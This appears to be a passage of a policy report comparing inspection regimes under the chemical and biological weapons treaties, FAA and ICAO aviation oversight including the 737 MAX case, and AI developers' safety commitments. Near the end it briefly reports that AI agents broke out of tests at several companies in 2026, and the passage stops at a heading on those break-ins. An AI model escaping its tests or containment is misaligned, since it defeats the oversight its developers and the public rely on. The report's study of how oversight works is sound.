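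On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the 218-page draft and said no changes could save it. USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) contains his full speech. Mahley argued that the negotiators had wrongly copied the Chemical Weapons Convention. The ingredients of nerve gas are toxic and corrosive, so only a limited number of recognisable factories make them, but almost any biological site of some size could be used for weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and they kept changing.

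Suppose a country has 20,000 such sites and inspectors visit 50 of them a year, chosen at random. Each site then has a 0.25% chance of being visited that year. Even if a visit always exposed a weapon, the penalty would have to be more than 400 times the gain from cheating to deter a government that thought only one year ahead. In practice the chance of detection would be even lower, because the government would not declare the site. Mahley added that most visits would go to the countries with the most biological industry, which were the least likely to cheat.

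Mahley also wanted to protect government and commercial secrets. The United States had the largest declared biological defence programme, and details of it could help an attacker. A plant's capacity can reveal the size of a product's market, and its layout can reveal why one firm produces more cheaply than another. A competitor could also falsely accuse a company, which might be able to refute the charge only by showing inspectors more than it wanted to.

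American drug companies shared this worry, and their trade association, PhRMA, opposed routine visits. It had supported the Chemical Weapons Convention a few years earlier, so it did not object to arms inspections in general. One difference is that a drug company's most valuable secret may be a living strain of cells, and an inspector who took a tiny sample could in principle grow more of it for a rival.

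According to the Acronym Institute, about fifty countries, nearly all the participants, had spoken in favour of finishing the negotiations. Some diplomats suspected that a few had done so only because they expected the Americans to refuse. According to the introduction to Mahley's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), James Leonard, a former US disarmament ambassador, argued that even an imperfect protocol would have made the United States safer. The talks then collapsed (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*).

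Mahley was probably right that routine visits would seldom have found a weapon, but his argument is weaker against investigations of suspicious sites. After Sverdlovsk, American officials knew which laboratory they wanted to inspect but lacked the right to do so.

### The talks in 2026

Members did not seriously return to verification until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group failed to finish its report in December 2025 and has been meeting in Geneva since. By late August 2026, delegates had provisionally accepted 93.5% of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

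An agreement is further off than the percentage suggests, because every member has to consent and none is bound by the parts it has accepted until all have accepted the whole text. The text also would not create inspections. Members agree only that their next review conference, in 2027, should set up another group to study verification. In February they were still arguing over which articles that group should consider and whether to mention "legally-binding" measures. The American delegation questioned those words again in August, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

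Washington and Moscow both say they want verification. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) urged other governments to use the political opening and worry less about the details. The arms control site The Trench was more sceptical and titled its comment *A very thin gruel, indeed*.

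Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called in September 2026 for a binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism, according to Novosti's *LAVROV UPOZORIO*. But Guthrie names Russia and Iran as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions, while the vast majority broadly supported the draft's direction.

The UN Secretary-General can already investigate an alleged biological or chemical attack, under procedures that date from 1990. Russia, China, Iran and 15 other countries asked for a review of these procedures in October, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). The procedures apply only after an alleged attack, so they would not have covered the secret Soviet weapons production.

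The working group's last session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding" without an agreement.

### How chemical inspections work

The Chemical Weapons Convention also uses the general purpose criterion. Any toxic chemical is illegal as a weapon, including chlorine, which water companies use every day. But the treaty adds three lists, called schedules, so that inspectors know where to begin.

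| List | Examples | Peaceful uses | Main limits and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Almost none | Each country may hold at most 1 tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Modest, such as inks and dyes | Plants usually declare amounts above 1 tonne a year, and inspections start at 10 tonnes |
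| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Very large, such as plastics | Plants declare production above 30 tonnes a year, and inspections start at 200 tonnes |

Many plants that make other organic chemicals must also declare themselves, because a government could convert some of them to weapons production.

Each government must set up a national authority to which companies report. The authority passes the figures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends inspectors. They compare the plant and its records with the declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. A Schedule 2 plant gets at least 48 hours' notice and a visit of up to four days, while a Schedule 3 plant gets five days' notice and a one-day visit. As with nuclear safeguards, the government is answerable for every company in its territory, including foreign-owned ones.

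#### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections cover only declared plants, but any member can demand a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member's territory. The host cannot refuse under the treaty, and the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The host gets at least 12 hours' warning before the inspectors reach the country. It may then keep them outside the site for up to 108 hours while they watch the exits.

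No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that demands one may have to reveal what its spies know, and if the inspectors find nothing, it will look foolish and may face a demand in return. It can also ask questions in private. The United States further weakened the threat of inspection in its law implementing the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) explains that the law lets the president block a challenge inspection and bars inspectors from taking samples abroad for analysis. Supporters of the treaty feared that other countries would use this as an excuse to do the same.

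#### Trade secrets

Inspection teams are international, so they may include people from rival countries. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, found that this was the industry's main worry. It concluded that companies could manage the risk of losing secrets with preparation. They can cover sensitive equipment, and their government can agree in advance with the OPCW on what inspectors will see at a particular plant. In a challenge inspection, the host can restrict access to things unrelated to chemical weapons, but it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns in another way. The study also noted that a determined spy had many other ways to steal a secret, so inspections might add little to the risk.

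#### Trade with countries outside the treaty

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not supply Schedule 1 chemicals to countries that have not joined, and since 2000 they may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with them either. Exporting Schedule 3 chemicals to these countries requires a written assurance about how the buyer will use them. A country that stays out therefore avoids inspection but loses some of its trade, which makes free-riding less attractive. The Biological Weapons Convention bans members from helping anyone acquire biological weapons, but it has no such restrictions on ordinary trade with non-members.

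### Why chemical companies helped to write the rules

Chemical companies had been divided over inspections because they feared exposing their secrets. During the 1980s, private firms sold chemicals that helped Iraq and other countries make weapons. At a conference in Canberra in September 1989, representatives of 95% of the world's chemical producers promised 70 governments to help achieve a ban on chemical weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*.

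The chemical industry already had a poor reputation after the Bhopal disaster, so being linked to poison gas was a serious threat. Most companies also lost very little revenue by supporting a ban, because chemical weapons were not an important market for them. They would have found it harder to support a treaty that restricted their main products.

Chemical manufacturers also gained from being involved early. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which ran Responsible Care, helped draft the rules on inspections and confidential information and tested them in seven full trial inspections at chemical plants. This account comes from *Industry, business support CWC*, a White House briefing meant to persuade the Senate to ratify the treaty, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. The briefing also estimated that fewer than 2,000 American companies would have any duties under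 the treaty. More than 90% of them would only fill in a two-page form each year, and about 140 were likely to face routine inspections. The Office of Technology Assessment had warned that reporting would burden small firms more than large ones.

The threat of trade restrictions gave American companies another reason to want the United States to join. The association estimated that staying out would put $500–600 million of trade a year at risk. That is small compared with the $60 billion of exports that its president, Fred Webber, claimed for the industry in a letter quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC*, so trade was probably not the only motive. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997, five days before it came into force.

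The association had never expelled a member from Responsible Care, but it supported inspections backed by law. These positions are consistent because a treaty would also bind its members' competitors, at home and in most other countries.

### Weapons destroyed and weapons used

On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons. By then inspectors had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes that members had declared (OPCW, 2023). Eight countries had declared these weapons (NACWC, India's national authority). Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*), almost all of the total. The work finished 11 years after the treaty's final deadline, mainly because burning or neutralising nerve gas safely is slow and expensive.

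Governments probably would not have trusted one another enough to destroy their chemical weapons without inspectors. But the figure for destroyed weapons covers only the stockpiles that governments declared, and some governments kept or made more. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the Chemical Weapons Convention.

#### Syria

Syria was also outside the convention in August 2013, when rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria avoided them by joining under a deal between the United States and Russia. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy.

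Syrian forces continued to attack with chlorine and sarin. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government, and that autumn Russia ended the team's work with a Security Council veto. OPCW members, who have no vetoes, voted in 2018 to let the organisation's staff name those responsible, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights.

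President Assad fell in December 2024, and Syria has since recovered its rights. In August 2026 the new authorities and the OPCW destroyed 42 munitions left over from Assad's programme, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. About ten years earlier, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of everything Assad's government had declared.

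#### The Novichok poisonings

In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its whole declared stock of chemical weapons. Six months later somebody used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The same nerve agent killed a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, in July 2018. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. In 2020 somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok.

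The British government holds Russia responsible for all of this, and says Russia very probably killed Navalny with another toxin, epibatidine, in 2024. Russia denies it. Using a Novichok as a weapon was already illegal in 2018, but Novichoks were not on the treaty's lists until members added them in 2019. An assassination takes so little poison that routine inspections of chemical plants would be very unlikely to detect it.

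#### Aum Shinrikyo

On 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese religious sect Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. They had built a sarin plant and bought the ingredients through front companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force, but even if it had been, its inspectors might not have found the plant, because the sect would not have declared it.

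Treaties apply to groups like this only through national law. Japan had no law against making sarin at the time, and passed one within weeks of the attack. The Chemical Weapons Convention now obliges every member to make producing such weapons a crime. The sect had also tried, unsuccessfully, to make biological weapons, even though Japan had belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention since 1982.

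### Detecting a breach and punishing it

| Breach | Detection | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons, 1975 to about 1992 | Suspicion in 1979, strong evidence from a defector in 1989 | Private pressure and a few visits |
| Syrian attacks after joining, 2014–2018 | International investigators confirmed them, usually within months | Air strikes by the United States, Britain and France, and later the loss of voting rights |
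| Salisbury poisoning, 2018 | Britain identified the agent within days, and the OPCW confirmed it within weeks | Sanctions, expelled diplomats and later a lost seat on the OPCW's council |

Routine inspections of declared plants uncovered none of these breaches. The chemical treaty was more useful after an attack, because the OPCW already had trained staff and trusted laboratories that could establish the facts even when a government denied them. In Sverdlovsk, independent scientists had to wait 13 years to investigate. Routine inspections may also have discouraged some governments from misusing their chemical plants, but there is no way to count any violations they prevented.

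Better detection did not bring reliable punishment. The air strikes on Syria took place outside the treaty, and Syria kept its vote for more than seven years after the chlorine attacks began. Russia can veto any Security Council penalty. It lost its seat on the Executive Council by a single vote in 2023 and failed to win it back in 2024 and 2025, according to TASS's *Russia calls on OPCW member states to support its candidacy* (2026). A government willing to use nerve agents abroad may not care much about the embarrassment of losing a seat. By contrast, Japan could execute 13 members of Aum Shinrikyo because its courts had power over them.

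Inspections also depend on funding from the governments being inspected. Business Standard's *Iran slams US over unpaid OPCW dues* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Iran's foreign minister accused the United States of crippling the OPCW by not paying its dues. The minister, whose government has its own dispute with the United States, cited a Reuters report of a budget crisis.

### Is biology simply harder to inspect?

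Mahley's speech suggests a serious objection to comparing the two treaties. The chemical treaty may have inspections partly because chemical plants are easier to inspect than biological ones. A militarily useful chemical stockpile weighs hundreds or thousands of tonnes and takes years to destroy. A biologist can grow a dangerous quantity of bacteria from a single vial, then kill the culture and disinfect the tank before inspectors arrive. Adding the same inspections to the biological treaty might therefore have achieved much less than they did in the chemical one.

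Experience in Iraq suggests that biological inspections can work. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need. Iraq could not explain the difference, and in July 1995 it admitted that it had produced biological agents in bulk for an offensive programme. It denied putting them into weapons until August, when it admitted filling bombs and missile warheads after the defection of Hussein Kamel, who had overseen its weapons programmes. But the inspectors needed four years, and they had unusually wide powers over a defeated country, which no large country would grant them voluntarily.

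Diplomats negotiated the biological weapons treaty during the Cold War, when the Soviet Union rejected inspections on its territory, and finished the chemical weapons treaty just after the Cold War ended. Chemical companies helped design the inspections for their industry, while drug companies resisted being inspected. Any of these differences could explain part of what happened later.

The results do not consistently favor the treaty with inspections. No government since 1975 has used biological weapons on a scale close to that of Syria's chemical attacks. Guthrie gives the Biological Weapons Convention much of the credit for these weapons spreading less widely than many people had feared. Another likely reason is that germs are slow and unpredictable on a battlefield and can infect the attacker's own side, so most armies had little use for them with or without a treaty.

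## Civil aviation: international standards, national regulators and delegated checks

Civil aviation combines a binding international agreement with supervised self-regulation. The treaty's international auditors examine governments, whereas inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention enter private factories. Each government supervises its own airlines and manufacturers, and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking for it.

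### Standards that states may depart from

The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually called the Chicago Convention, came into force in 1947. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 member states. ICAO sets standards for pilots' licences, air traffic control, airworthiness and much else, and leaves governments to enforce them.

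ICAO can change a standard without negotiating a new treaty. Two-thirds of its elected Council must vote for the change, which then takes effect unless a majority of member states object. In the talks on biological weapons, by contrast, a single member can block any decision.

States accept this partly because they can opt out. A government that can't or won't follow a standard must tell ICAO how its own practice differs, and ICAO tells the other members. But other states are obliged to recognise its certificates for aircraft and crew only if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as the minimum standards. An aircraft that did not meet a standard when its government certified it must carry a list of the ways it fell short and needs permission from every country it enters.

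Governments also have a broader power over foreign airlines, because no airline may run scheduled flights into a country without that country's permission.

ICAO's own penalties are weaker. Its Council can rule on disputes, and a state in default can lose its vote. In May 2025 the Council found that Russia had breached the convention in the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which killed 298 people in 2014. Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice, and under the convention an appeal suspends most Council decisions until the court rules.

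### Auditing governments

ICAO has audited its members' supervision of aviation safety since 1999. Auditors work through at least 851 questions and mark each answer satisfactory or unsatisfactory, according to La Nación's *Costa Rica cae en nota de seguridad aérea de OACI*. ICAO publishes the results as a percentage score.

By the end of 2024 ICAO had audited 187 states, and their average score was 67.71% (ICAO, 2025). States did worst at investigating accidents (56%) and resolving safety problems (57%). Nine "significant safety concerns" remained open, in Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. Such a concern means that the government is not supervising well enough. It does not necessarily point to a fault in any airline or aircraft, according to ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*. The auditors also examined the FAA in 2024 and found no such concerns,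 according to The Air Current.

The scores can go out of date. Costa Rica's fell from 89.7% in 2017 to 61.9% in late 2025, and its score for licensing staff fell from 91.3% to 39.2%. For most of that time, anyone who looked up the country would have seen the old result. Governments can also ask to postpone an audit, often at short notice, and ICAO has had to urge them to do so only for compelling reasons.

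Fatal accidents have fallen steadily since the audits began, although traffic has grown. ICAO gives its audits part of the credit and compares the actual number of accidents with the number expected if the accident rate had stayed at its best level from 1975 to 1999. Better aircraft, warning systems and training would probably have reduced the rate further even without the audits, so the comparison can't show how much they contributed.

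### Closing a market to another country's airlines

A poor ICAO score matters more when another government acts on it. Since 1992 the FAA has made its own assessments of countries whose airlines fly to the United States or want to. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* explains that the agency judges a country's regulator against ICAO's standards and does not rate individual airlines. Some researchers have proposed certifying countries' oversight of AI in the same way.

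A country whose regulator meets the standards is in Category 1, and the rest are in Category 2. Under the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer surveillance, but may not add or change any. Airlines with no such flights may not start any. The only exception is for flights using aircraft hired, with crews, from a properly supervised airline.

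#### Mexico

The FAA put Mexico in Category 2 in May 2021, and US airlines had to stop selling seats under their own names on Mexican-operated flights (FAA, *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico's Safety Assessment*, 2021). Mexican airlines had 32% of the market between the two countries before the downgrade and, according to Argus, about 27% in the first half of 2023. Some of that decline may reflect the uneven recovery from the pandemic.

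Mexico returned to Category 1 in September 2023. The FAA had helped by repeatedly sending experts, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023). The FAA has since assessed Mexico again, and in October 2026 the Mexican regulator said the FAA had raised 21 observations on 339 items. La Razón's *Auditoría de FAA arroja 21 observaciones de seguridad* (2026) reports that the final result is due in February 2027.

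#### India

ICAO's auditors raised two significant safety concerns about India in December 2012 and were satisfied by August 2013 that India had resolved them. The FAA nevertheless audited India itself that September and downgraded it from Category 1 in January 2014, as ETV Bharat's *FAA Completes Audit Of India's Aviation Safety Oversight Standards* (2026) reports. The main reason was a shortage of flight operations inspectors, according to Hindustan Times' *US FAA to assess India's aviation safety oversight*. India regained Category 1 in April 2015.

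The FAA completed another audit of India on 20 November 2026, but the result is still pending. Before the audit, the Indian regulator inspected the country's airlines intensively, concentrating on Air India and IndiGo, and told them to correct serious faults. So the prospect of a downgrade can change behaviour before the FAA imposes one, though a regulator that works hardest just before an inspection may relax afterwards.

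#### Who pays for a downgrade

A downgrade punishes airlines for their government's failings. That is unfair to careful airlines, but it gives every airline a reason to press for a better-funded regulator, much as the shared danger gave American nuclear operators a reason to inspect one another. However, the FAA is not a neutral judge, because American airlines may gain market share when Mexican airlines lose it, although American airlines that sell seats on Mexican flights also lose business.

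The penalty's effect depends on how much a country wants access to the American market. Russia had little access left to lose when ICAO raised its concern in 2022, because the United States and the European Union had already closed their airspace to Russian airlines over the invasion of Ukraine.

### Why the FAA relies on manufacturers' employees

A new aircraft needs two FAA certificates before it can carry passengers. A *type certificate* confirms that the design meets the safety rules, and an *airworthiness certificate* confirms that the particular finished aircraft matches that design and is safe to fly. The FAA can delegate work on both.

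At Boeing, a dedicated unit does the delegated work. Its members are Boeing employees, but they represent the FAA. Engineers outside the unit supply the evidence, and unit members decide whether it meets the FAA's rules. The FAA sets the standards, decides what to delegate and audits the unit.

The main argument for this arrangement is that expertise is scarce. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power*, a defence of delegation on the travel blog View from the Wing, says the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers and Boeing has 40,000 or more engineers. The exact numbers matter less than the gap, which the FAA could not close without hiring a large part of the industry. Company engineers also know a design from its first drawings, while officials see it later and in less detail.

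Defenders can also point out that the FAA has delegated work for decades, and that US passenger airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025. But that record excludes crashes of American-built aircraft flown by foreign airlines, including the 737 MAX crashes.

The obvious objection is that the employees who represent the FAA depend on Boeing for their pay and promotion. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. The FAA used to appoint these representatives itself, but a rule change weakened its control over them, and from 2009 Boeing chose them.

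### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus began to offer a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, the 737's main rival. Boeing answered with the 737 MAX, which *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) describes as the 12th derivative of the 737. Updating the 737 was faster than designing a new aircraft, and airlines would save money if their pilots needed little retraining. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

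The MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. It relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly even when the actual angle was safe.

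The FAA at first kept much of the certification work, but it delegated more as the project went on, including the safety assessment that covered MCAS. The agency lacked some of the information it needed to supervise that work.

- *The software became more powerful.* MCAS was originally meant for unusual manoeuvres at high speed and could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Some FAA test staff knew, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilots' training did not.
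- *Pilots might react too slowly.* Boeing assumed that a crew would respond to a false activation within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA.
- *Boeing played down how new the software was.* In 2013 its staff decided not to describe MCAS outside the company as a new function, because this might lead to more certification work and training. An employee who represented the FAA agreed with the decision.

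In March 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed still had the weaker version of MCAS in mind. The FAA approved the design on 8 March 2017.

The third item weakens the case for delegation the most. A regulator with too few engineers might have missed the other two under any system, but delegation depends on the company's representatives telling the FAA things their employer would rather keep quiet.

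### The two crashes and the inquiries

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had set off MCAS, software the pilots had never heard of, and they tried to counter it until they lost control. The FAA reminded crews how to respond to such a fault but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a correction. In its own analysis, the FAA estimated that without the correction there might be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157.

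China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European Union the day after that, while the FAA waited until 13 March. Foreign regulators had relied on the FAA's approval of the design, but they could act before the FAA did because they had the power to refuse an aircraft. Several then insisted on reviewing the corrected aircraft themselves.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed both Boeing and the FAA. It found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, its customers and pilots, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Republicans on the committee called the report partisan, but a panel of ten aviation authorities had already concluded in October 2019 that the FAA did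 not know enough about the MCAS software to assess it properly. In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. A jury later acquitted the only one to stand trial.

Other official findings were less critical of the system. A committee appointed by the US transportation secretary judged in January 2020 that delegation was sound and should be improved rather than replaced. Indonesian investigators also found faults in maintenance and in how the crew handled the emergency. These faults help to explain the Lion Air crash, but a safe design should not have depended so heavily on one sensor.

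### The 2020 law and the return of delegation

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but tightened the rules for it. The FAA must now approve each person a manufacturer picks for delegated work, and company managers may not interfere with them. Manufacturers must disclose any system that moves the controls without a pilot's command. Before delegating decisions on critical design features, the FAA must also check the company's assumptions about how pilots will react.

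The FAA's approval of a smaller version, the MAX-7, in August 2026 gives some idea of the change. The process took almost a decade. The agency said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and pilots' responses (FAA, 2026). It also required changes to the software and the crew's warning system.

Separately, the FAA had taken back the final check on each new aircraft.

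| Date | Who issued airworthiness certificates |
|---|---|
| November 2019 | The FAA took over for every 737 MAX |
| February 2022 | The FAA took over for every 787, because of production faults |
| September 2025 | Boeing and the FAA began to take alternate weeks for some aircraft of both types |
| July 2026 | Boeing resumed the task for all aircraft of both types |

The FAA took over the final check of each new 737 MAX from Boeing, but this did not solve Boeing's production problems. The FAA had been issuing the certificates for every new MAX for four years when, in January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Workers had left out the bolts that should have held it, and an inspector looking at a finished aircraft cannot easily see missing bolts behind a wall panel.

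This supports the FAA's case for handing the task back to Boeing. FAA (2025) argued that its inspectors could then spend more time watching critical stages of assembly. The FAA and Boeing had issued certificates in alternate weeks, which allowed a comparison, and FAA (2026) reported similar production quality whichever side issued them. The test was sensible, but Boeing knew it was being tested and had good reason to be careful, so the results don't show whether it will stay careful.

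The FAA had been less thorough before. According to View from the Wing, its officials tried to restore Boeing's authority in August 2023, and the Transportation Department's inspector general later found that they had used no objective criteria and had relied on only three inspections for the 787.

### Conditions that favour aviation

An airliner cannot crash unnoticed. The Chicago Convention requires the country where a fatal accident happens to hold an inquiry, and flight recorders usually show what went wrong. Within days of the second MAX crash, regulators recognised that it resembled the first. Problems are much harder to see before an accident. Nobody outside Boeing, for example, could see how its engineers had tested MCAS.

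**Passengers avoid airlines they think unsafe.** Unlike the neighbours of a chemical plant, the people most at risk are also the customers. They know little about aircraft design, so they mostly react to crashes and groundings, but their reaction can be expensive. The MAX crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion in compensation, lost sales and other expenses. The risk of such losses did not deter the company, because it underestimated the danger and expected to save money by avoiding extra training.

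**Governments can refuse access to their markets.** A country can stop foreign aircraft from landing, which gives it influence over airlines and manufacturers that it has no power to inspect in their home countries. Countries with large markets that others badly want to enter have the most influence, so the United States can put far more pressure on Mexico than the reverse.

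## What AI developers have promised and done since 2023

Frontier AI developers in the United States have mostly written the rules they check themselves against, whereas Boeing's employees check its designs against rules the FAA wrote. Since 2023 these developers have made promises to governments and published policies on when a model would be too dangerous to release or to keep training. Rost considers these commitments the most weakly designed of the six arrangements in the comparison, but included them because in practice they govern the most capable AI systems. In 2026 AI agents broke out of tests at several companies, which put more pressure on the promises.

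### How a frontier safety policy works

A *frontier safety policy* is a developer's published statement of which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google followed within a year. The policies differ in detail but share four parts.

1. *A capability threshold.* The company describes an ability that would make a model much more dangerous. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who wanted to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
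2. *A test.* Staff and outside experts probe the model for that ability before release. It is easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, so a company may have to act before it is sure.
3. *Safeguards.* If the model passes the threshold, the company must add protections. Some limit what users can get from the model, such as filters that block dangerous answers. Others protect the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the filters.
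4. *A decision.* The company's own executives judge whether the model has passed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. At Anthropic the chief executive and a designated safety officer did this, and the board approved changes to the policy.

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows both the value and the weakness of such a policy. The company could not rule out that the model had passed the weapons threshold, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. But eight days earlier it had narrowed the security standard for that level. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out at the time that the standard no longer required defences against theft by employees who already had access to the systems that process the weights. The change may have been reasonable, since disloyal insiders are very hard to stop, but Anthropic could make it without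 anyone else's permission.

### Promises in Washington and Seoul

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House, and nine more companies had signed by July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks with governments and one another, protect model weights, and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. They intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

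That same month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members coordinate how they manage risks. Amazon and Meta have since joined. Membership is voluntary, and the Forum has no legal power over its members.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out whether the companies had kept their commitments. They first had to decide what the commitments meant, because the wording was often vague. For the first seven signatories, the commitments applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. Taken literally, this meant that a company whose models stayed just behind the leader's had no obligations. The White House changed the wording for later signatories to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best.

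Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses and whether it had a programme to detect disloyal staff. They answered each question for all 16 signatories, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if it had published enough evidence that it was doing what it had promised.

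The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, did worst with 13%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, perhaps only because the largest developers both join such bodies and publish more.

These scores measure disclosure, and a company may do more than it discloses. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and companies have good reason to keep their defences against theft secret. Some signatories also hardly develop models of their own, so they have few weights to protect. The 17% is therefore weak evidence that companies neglected security, and better evidence that the commitments were flawed. Nobody had set up a way to check compliance, so about a year and a half later an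 outsider could not tell which companies guarded their weights.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East made more specific promises. Each would publish a safety policy before the next summit, in February 2025, and say what level of risk it considered intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model. This was close to a joint agreement to stop that would let developers escape the race between A and B, but each company set its own limit and faced no penalty for exceeding it. By March 2025, 20 companies had signed, and METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted 12 companies with published policies.

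### Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy included an unusually firm promise to pause training or delay release if its models' capabilities grew faster than it could put the required safeguards in place, whatever its competitors did. It removed that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It would instead publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of its planned safety work. In April 2025 OpenAI had similarly reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

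*AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because the least careful companies would then set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models.

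That argument is plausible, but any developer can make it. If each company believes it is more careful than the others, each has a reason to carry on and none will stop.

Chris Painter, METR's director of policy, told Time magazine that the change was understandable, and he liked the new reports. But he worried that without a fixed threshold for halting development, the danger could rise gradually and never reach a moment that raised the alarm. Thomas blames competition, which he thinks left Anthropic no choice. He says OpenAI had responded to the same pressure by spending less time on safety tests before release. Anthropic did have a choice, since it could have kept the pledge and accepted a competitive disadvantage. But it had presented itself as the most safety-minded of the leading developers, so its retreat suggests that few others would accept that disadvantage alone.

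### The break-ins of 2026

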